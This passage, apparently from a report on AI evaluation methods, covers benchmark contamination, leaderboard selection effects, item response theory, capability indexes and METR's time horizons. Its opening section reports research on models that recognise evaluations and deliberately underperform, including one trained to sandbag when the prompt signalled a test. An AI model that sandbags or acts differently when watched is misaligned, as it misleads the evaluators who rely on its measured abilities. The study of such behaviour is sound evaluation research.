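Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that the most advanced models can tell when someone is evaluating them, and can behave differently as a result. If a model does worse whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test does not remove that bias.

Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer incorrectly when the prompt indicated an evaluation. It got about 85% of questions right without that signal and 4% with it. A thousand independent runs with the signal would give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 5%, about 80 points below what the model could do.

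That model underperformed by design, so it doesn't show how often released models underperform. Outside evaluators may have to rely partly on the developer to judge whether they have underestimated a model. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says that many of its checks against underestimating the model relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that METR hadn't missed any elicitation techniques and that there was no particular reason to expect the model to hide its abilities.

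### How much margin to leave

Evaluators disagree about what to do when a model's best measured performance may understate what it can do. One response is to add a safety margin to the measurement. METR did something similar for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected the trend in capabilities into the future and compared the predicted level, rather than the measured one, with the dangers it was concerned about.

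The other response is to search so aggressively that the result can serve as an upper limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two such limits. The first is on what a hostile person could achieve by modifying the model or building software around it, and the second is on how dangerous the model itself might be in real use if it had held back during testing. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss aimed at the first.

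An upper limit of the first kind holds only if attackers can't search better than the evaluators did. That was a reasonable assumption for gpt-oss at release, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. The assumption becomes less safe as methods improve, because nobody can recall an open model. But wide margins can lead a developer to restrict a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

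The published measurements don't support one standard margin. In AISI's hacking tests, the larger budget multiplied the time horizon by seven. By AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, this equals about 13 months of progress. In METR's software tests, quadrupling the budget made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's performance. A margin based on METR's result would have been far too small for AISI's tasks.

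An evaluator who has measured scores at several token budgets can use them to set at least part of the margin. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so if the pattern continued, an attacker with 200 million tokens would succeed about 41% of the time. This calculation accounts for a larger budget, but not for a better scaffold or a model that deliberately underperformed in the evaluation.

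## Reusing the same test

Developers score version after version of their models on the same few benchmarks, and this reuse can move a score away from the capability it stood for. Test tasks or their solutions may reach the training data, which is contamination. Developers may also pick whichever version scored highest, which favours lucky versions, or train models on tasks of the same form as the test. Each leaves a different sign:

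| What happened | Score on new tasks of the same form | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Falls | The model can recite test tasks or solutions |
| Choosing the highest score | Falls by about as much as luck had raised it | Rejected versions do nearly as well on a retest |
| Training on the test's form | Holds up | The lead shrinks when the form changes or competitors get the same practice |

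### Test tasks in the training data

Many developers train models on the public software projects behind SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

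OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. Such recall proves that a model saw a task in training, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score, since the model might have solved the task anyway.

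Developers can search their training data for benchmark text and remove it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, looked for matching sequences of eight words or word pieces and deleted documents that overlapped heavily with test items. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data were contaminated. In a collection of ten million documents, 0.026% would be 2,600 documents, more than enough to cover a benchmark of 500 tasks.

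Searches for matching text miss paraphrased test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports the results of training models on such paraphrases at about the rate they occur naturally. Scores rose on the paraphrased items and on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. An evaluator who kept half of a benchmark secret could therefore miss this kind of contamination, because scores on the secret half would rise too.

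A model can also find the answers during the test. Epoch AI warns that agents with web search sometimes reach the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each once on 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer will report about 75%. On 500 new tasks, the version with that score would score about 70%.

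Most of this inflation comes from the first versions tested. The best of ten versions would score about 73% and the best of 1,000 about 77%. Real versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, which makes their errors similar and reduces the inflation. Some versions are also better than others. If their true success rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, about half of the top-scoring version's lead would be real.

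The inflation can grow much faster if a participant uses each score to design the next submission. If someone submits 500 sets of random guesses to a contest with 500 true-or-false questions, the best set will score about 57%. If they then reverse every set that scored below 50% and submit the majority answer to each question, this combined entry will score about 79%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. This works because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines that information.

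In *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt's remedy, also called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Most random guesses would then reveal almost nothing. For k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

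(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k and raises the bound by only about 26%. However, halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many test items, while halving an ordinary standard error takes four times as many. The guarantee also weakens if participants open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

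*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a hidden test set that developers can repeatedly use to check results from their own training data. A program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only that they are close, and if they differ, it reports the hidden-set score with random noise added. Developers learn so little about the hidden set from each check that they can run a very large number of checks, as long as the two scores don't differ too often.

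Both remedies require someone other than the developers to hold the answers, so they can't protect a benchmark that developers can download and run themselves. They may also guard against more overfitting than usually occurs. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

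Chatbot Arena, which rates models from visitors' votes, became the best-known case of selective submission. Companies could test many variants there and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

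To measure the benefit of submitting a model more than once, researchers submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which runs the site, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical models was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. The gap was noise, but picking the higher of two noisy ratings creates a bias even when the models are identical. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. It points out that the simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depend on how much the simulation assumes variants differ. The paper also reports these gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about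 50 points for 20 in another.

LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The identical models' ratings had 95% intervals of about ±21 points. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 20 points when the company chose it. The gain shrinks as new votes arrive, and would halve once there were as many new votes as old ones. Under its policy since September 2025, LMArena lets every provider test several variants privately and marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

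Collecting new votes corrects a rating that was inflated by luck, but not one that was inflated by training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

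### Building the test again

The most direct way to check a heavily used test is to build a new one the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. They took new pictures from the original sources and copied the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

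The models ranked in almost the same order on the new pictures as on the old ones. Each point of improvement on the original ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. If years of tuning to the old pictures had inflated the scores, newer models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new pictures were slightly harder.

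*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces some of that extra difficulty to how the team chose pictures. The team had matched the two ImageNet sets on how often people agreed that a picture showed what its label said. But each picture's agreement rate was a noisy estimate from a limited number of people, so some unclear pictures got a high rate by luck and entered the new set. A replication can therefore make old scores look inflated when they weren't.

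Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this more thoroughly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

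Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some mathematics in addition to memorising part of the test.

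That reassuring result for leading models is from 2024, on problems that were already easy for them, and more recent evidence is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. Scores fell sharply on the altered tasks, but these may be somewhat harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were, so the drop isn't necessarily all due to overfitting. The paper also checks whether models solving tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 mention hidden test rules that weren't in their instructions or anything they had read during the task. A model that does so has probably seen the rules in training.

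Other tests have held up better. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), scores on the public tasks and a held-out set differ by only 2.7 points on average. But the same people built both sets. The public tasks are also new, so the small gap doesn't show that the scores will still agree after a year of use.

Keeping tasks private makes them leak more slowly, but testing a closed model still means sending them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked that way. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers among the tasks or noticing that the tasks resemble one company's training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their process.

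### Practice on the same kind of question

Testing models on new questions of the same kind doesn't reveal an advantage gained by practising that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 open models trained before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data shrank both gaps to about half a point.

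Memorised questions probably weren't the main reason newer models scored higher on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the scorer checked which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, like MMLU's, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU, because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

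Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found the same pattern in small mathematics models. In published results, versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel trained the base model and the fine-tuned versions on the benchmark's questions, rewarding answers that matched each model's own most common answer. They provided no correct answers except in one worked example. The average lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of a much stronger model kept an advantage.

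The original scores remain valid for someone who uses a model as it comes, since that person benefits from whatever practice it has had. Scores taken after equal practice better predict how a model will perform once it is fine-tuned. Giving models equal practice requires access to their internals, which rules out most leading models. The results also depend on the practice data. In Wang and Heckel's tests, one model's accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on which data they used for ordinary fine-tuning.

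### Broken tasks

Some tasks are faulty from the start, and reuse makes their effect on scores harder to see. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that passed only if the fix was written one way, such as with a function name that the task description never mentioned.

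That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A model that had memorised the original repairs could score higher, because it would know the function names that the tasks don't mention. Contamination can therefore raise a score while broken tasks lower it, and each effect can partly hide the other.

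Reviewing only the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did here, finds faults that lower scores but misses most of those that raise them. OpenAI's next audit looked for both kinds in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended after the first audit. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by human engineers found 249. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was tests that checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass.

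The top score of 80.3%, or about 587 passes, shows that models pass broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of those passes may have been good repairs that happened to satisfy an unfair test, so we can't tell from the audit what the corrected score would be.

### Do rankings survive?

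The rebuilt ImageNet test is the best evidence that reusing a test distorts rankings less than scores. All the models lost about the same number of points on the rebuilt test, so their order stayed almost the same. The models had also learned mostly from the same training pictures, and none had a large advantage on the test.

Language models aren't all trained on the same data, so some may be better prepared than others for a particular benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about roughly a quarter of the pairs. When they fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training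 data before testing it, the average rose to 0.76, or disagreement about one pair in eight. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in preparation. But the study covered only fairly small models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

Rankings are therefore most reliable when whatever distorts the scores affects every model about equally, as a harder set of pictures does. Contamination often affects some models more than others. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. An advantage of that size could easily change which model comes first.

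Even without such an advantage, models with similar scores can rank in a different order on a new set of tasks. On the teamwork benchmark with held-out tasks, Kendall's tau between the public and held-out rankings was 0.88, which means about 17 of the 276 pairs among the 24 ranked entries switched order.

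## Replacing a test without losing the scale

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, which leaves later models at most 2.4 points to gain. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, rounds the score to 98% and describes the tier as saturated.

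*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced a much harder test made up of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, and may spend up to $300 on the attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero. A chart that switched from one test to the other would show Astra falling from 98% to 3%, so evaluators need a way to put both tests on the same scale.

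Even revising a test can change its scale. An audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of the original problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that correcting them raised all models' scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. Some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% therefore probably came from the corrections rather than from better models. Running the same models on both versions shows how much of the rise the corrections caused.

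### From a score to an ability

Item response theory, the usual way to estimate a latent ability, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

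Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so a computer takes a table of which models passed which tasks and searches for the values that make those results most probable. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty. A task that weak models pass about as often as strong ones gets a discrimination near zero, which may mean the task is faulty. Because the calculation allows for difficulty, the models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the theory to recompute METR's time horizons.

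The theory also shows how much an evaluator loses when a test becomes too easy. Each task contributes an amount of information about θ equal to a²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per task | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
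| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | 25 |

If a model improves by one unit, it will pass about 73 of 100 tasks that it used to pass half the time. On 100 tasks that it used to pass 99% of the time, its average number of failures will drop from 1 to 0.4, a change that could easily go unnoticed in a single run of the test.

This loss of precision doesn't show in the percentage score, whose standard error shrinks near 100%. Tier 4 had 43 problems after the June 2026 correction. On a test of that size, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points at a score of 50% and only 2.3 points at 97.6%. But if a = 1 for every problem and all are equally difficult, the standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.3 units to 1.0 between the same two scores.

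Faulty tasks also distort ability estimates more when scores are near the top. Failing one of 43 tasks instead of two raises a model's estimated ability by 0.7 units, about eight times as much as one extra success would near the middle. If the model fails none, the best-fitting ability is infinite, and the evaluator has to add an assumption about which abilities are plausible. New tests have a similar problem when scores are near zero. A score of 3% on the Erdős problems gives about a ninth as much information per task as a score of 50% would, and the results don't show which of the four models that scored zero is best.

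### Linking an old test to a new one

To link two tests, an evaluator needs at least one model that has taken both. Suppose again that a = 1 and that all the tasks within a test are equally difficult, and set the old test's difficulty at zero. Model B scores 88% on the old test, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 1 unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty, at 4, which is 2 units above B's.

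B is the only connection between the tests, so an error in its score on the new test also moves C:

| B's score on the new test | New test's difficulty | C's ability | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 27% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 32% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Running C more often won't correct this. Every model scored only on the new test shifts by the same quarter of a unit, so the error affects comparisons with B and earlier models but not comparisons among those newer models. An error in B's score on the old test can cause a larger shift, because B is closer to 100% there. If B had scored 93% on it instead of 88%, B, the new test and C would all move up by 0.6 units relative to the old test.

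Each further replacement adds another link, with its own error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.25 units, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.5. Using several bridging models makes a link more precise, provided their errors are independent. If contamination raised all their scores on the old test, the new test would look harder than it is, and every later model would look too capable compared with models that had never seen the old tasks.

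GPT-6 Astra would be a poor choice for linking the two FrontierMath tests. Its scores of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems would put the Erdős problems about 7 units higher in difficulty if a = 1, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 units. A model that scored 88% and 27% on tests of the same sizes would give less than half that error. The Erdős problems also require a formal proof in Lean, while Tier 4 asks for a final answer. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it, so part of the 7-unit gap may reflect the difficulty of formalisation rather than of the mathematics.

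### Giving each model the tasks that separate it

Evaluators can avoid some of these large jumps by keeping a bank of tasks of known difficulty and adding harder ones as models improve. In adaptive testing, a program then gives each model the tasks with the largest a²P(1 − P) at its current estimated ability, where P is the model's probability of solving the task and a measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. Jo and Wilson combined this method with reworded questions.

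For example, suppose the difficulties in a bank range evenly from −5 to 5, every task has a = 1, and a model's ability is 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 units would take about 117 tasks chosen at random, but only about 45 with difficulties near 2, plus a few at the start to estimate the model's approximate ability.

When testing agents, the program should also consider cost. A task that a model passes half the time gives 2.8 times as much information as one it passes 90% of the time. But if the harder task costs ten times as much to run, the easier one gives more information per dollar.

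Adaptive testing doesn't help if every task in the bank is too easy. It also depends heavily on the stored difficulties, since two models may take almost entirely different tasks. Those difficulties are estimated from earlier models' results, and a new model trained on some kinds of task may do better on those tasks than the bank predicts. The program also tends to pick tasks whose discrimination looks high partly by luck, just as the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, so it will overstate the precision of its results.

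### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same curve to combine whole benchmarks into a single index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks to a common scale, as B did above. Epoch AI has since raised the number of benchmarks to 41.

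The index uses a benchmark's average score in place of the chance of success on a single task, and the benchmark's slope in place of discrimination. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to 145 better, but it also saturates sooner.

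Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which gives each a range of plausible values. It publishes the average for each model with a 90% interval and leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI's estimates would fit the benchmark scores just as well if it added ten points to every capability and difficulty, or doubled all the distances between them and halved all the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark that would be easy for recent models. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The ratio between two gains, however, is the same whatever the zero and the unit.

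Even such a ratio depends on the shape of the curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale and bend the curves to match. The new curves would fit the same scores equally well, but gains near the top would look larger than gains lower down.

The intervals can be wide compared with the progress people use the index to measure. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 128.8, with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7. That interval spans 6.5 points, more than five months of progress at the rate of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI found after April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because it is one of the scale's two fixed points, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

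The choice of benchmarks adds uncertainty that these intervals don't cover. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without adding any new results.

An old model's position can also change without anyone retesting it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models did well on them. As results from stronger models improve the data, those difficulty estimates change, and so do the capability estimates for models that took the same benchmarks earlier. New data can also change the estimated distance between the two fixed points. If that distance grows by 5%, Epoch AI still counts it as 20 points, so a model at 190 drops to about 187 even if its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before conversion to index points, hasn't changed.

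Voudouris and colleagues object to this kind of shift. It seems a minor defect for comparing models, as long as all the values come from the same version of the index. It is more serious for a developer that wants to write a fixed threshold, such as 170 points, into a safety policy.

### Did Anthropic's progress speed up?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used an index of this kind to study whether AI was speeding up its own development. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If so, Anthropic made about as much progress in that year as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

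The scores came from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to hugobowne's summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covered about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, and its values weren't comparable with Epoch AI's. If Anthropic also uses those benchmarks to guide training, its models' scores on them may rise faster than their abilities elsewhere.

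A ratio of growth rates avoids the arbitrary zero and unit, but it depends on which models are in the data. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. A jump alone explains the data poorly once the unreleased models are added.

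A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the points quite well. Both accounts describe roughly the same progress over the past year, but their forecasts differ because a jump might not happen again.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than its confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, where progress may have been unusually fast. Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later period look fast. A confidence interval for the two growth rates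 wouldn't account for either problem. In the other direction, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR also drew on interviews and internal company data, and found them consistent with a doubling. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement quoted by The Indian Express that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

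Separate work on the original index also suggests caution. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On real data, it detected that progress across the industry sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration that year in three of four metrics but warned, as METR later did, that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-verify answers. Ho and colleagues' false-alarm rate doesn't apply directly to METR's analysis, which used other data and evidence, but a bend in an index is weak evidence of acceleration by itself.

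### One ability or several

A single scale makes sense only if models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI takes these correlations as support for an index of one general capability. However, some of them may be very imprecise, since Epoch AI required only five shared models per pair. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

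Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Claude models tended to do better than this number predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

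High correlations can also arise without a general ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Newer AI models likewise tend to be larger and have more training of every kind, so they may do better on two benchmarks for separate reasons. Epoch AI acknowledges that training compute and release date strongly affect its correlations. METR's time-horizon data, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

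*AI Cartography* (ICML 2026) tries to separate these influences by dividing scores into broad ability, the quirks of each benchmark, and effects that many models share, such as those of size and common training choices. After the researchers controlled for general ability, scores on knowledge-heavy tests still rose strongly with model size, but scores on reasoning tests rose much less. This suggests that a larger model's lead on a knowledge test is partly specific to knowledge. But if greater size gives a model its general ability, controlling for size removes part of what the researchers want to measure.

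Differences in training can also hide agreement between benchmarks. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave models the same preparation for each test, the tests ranked them more similarly. Comparing models of similar size and age would remove some of the shared influences. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on one kind of task and see whether its scores on unrelated tasks rise.

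An evaluator who is replacing a test can check whether the old and new tests measure the same mixture of abilities by comparing models that took both. Suppose one model scores 88% on the old test and 20% on the new one, while another scores 80% and 40%. With a = 1, the new test is 3.4 units harder than the old one based on the first model's scores, but only 1.8 units harder based on the second's. If sampling error can't explain the gap, the tests probably measure different mixtures of abilities, and the position of every later model will depend on which model the evaluator used to link the tests. One remedy is to use separate scales, and Epoch AI publishes additional indexes for software engineering and for mathematics. Each of these draws on fewer benchmarks, so the links between old and new tests rest on less data.

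## A worked case: METR's time horizon measured again and again

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. Since then it has changed the tasks, the testing software and the way it fits the results, and several outsiders have reanalysed its data. These revisions moved the estimates for the newest models a great deal but hardly changed the long-run growth rate.

### From human times to a horizon

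METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Drew Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

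METR then fits its logistic curve to a model's runs, currently six per task:

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the curve predicts 80% success on 24-minute tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most probable. Many tasks are variations of one another, so METR (2026) sorts them into about 80 families and gives tasks in large families less weight. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

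METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling its own data. It draws about 80 task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the runs of each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the fitted horizons as the interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

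### Seventy-three new tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time of another 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

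METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. These are some of the changes, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
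| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All but one of these new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The additional long tasks helped most with Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12. METR had already dismissed the old upper limit as probably noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

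The older models mostly moved down and the newer ones up, which made recent growth look faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
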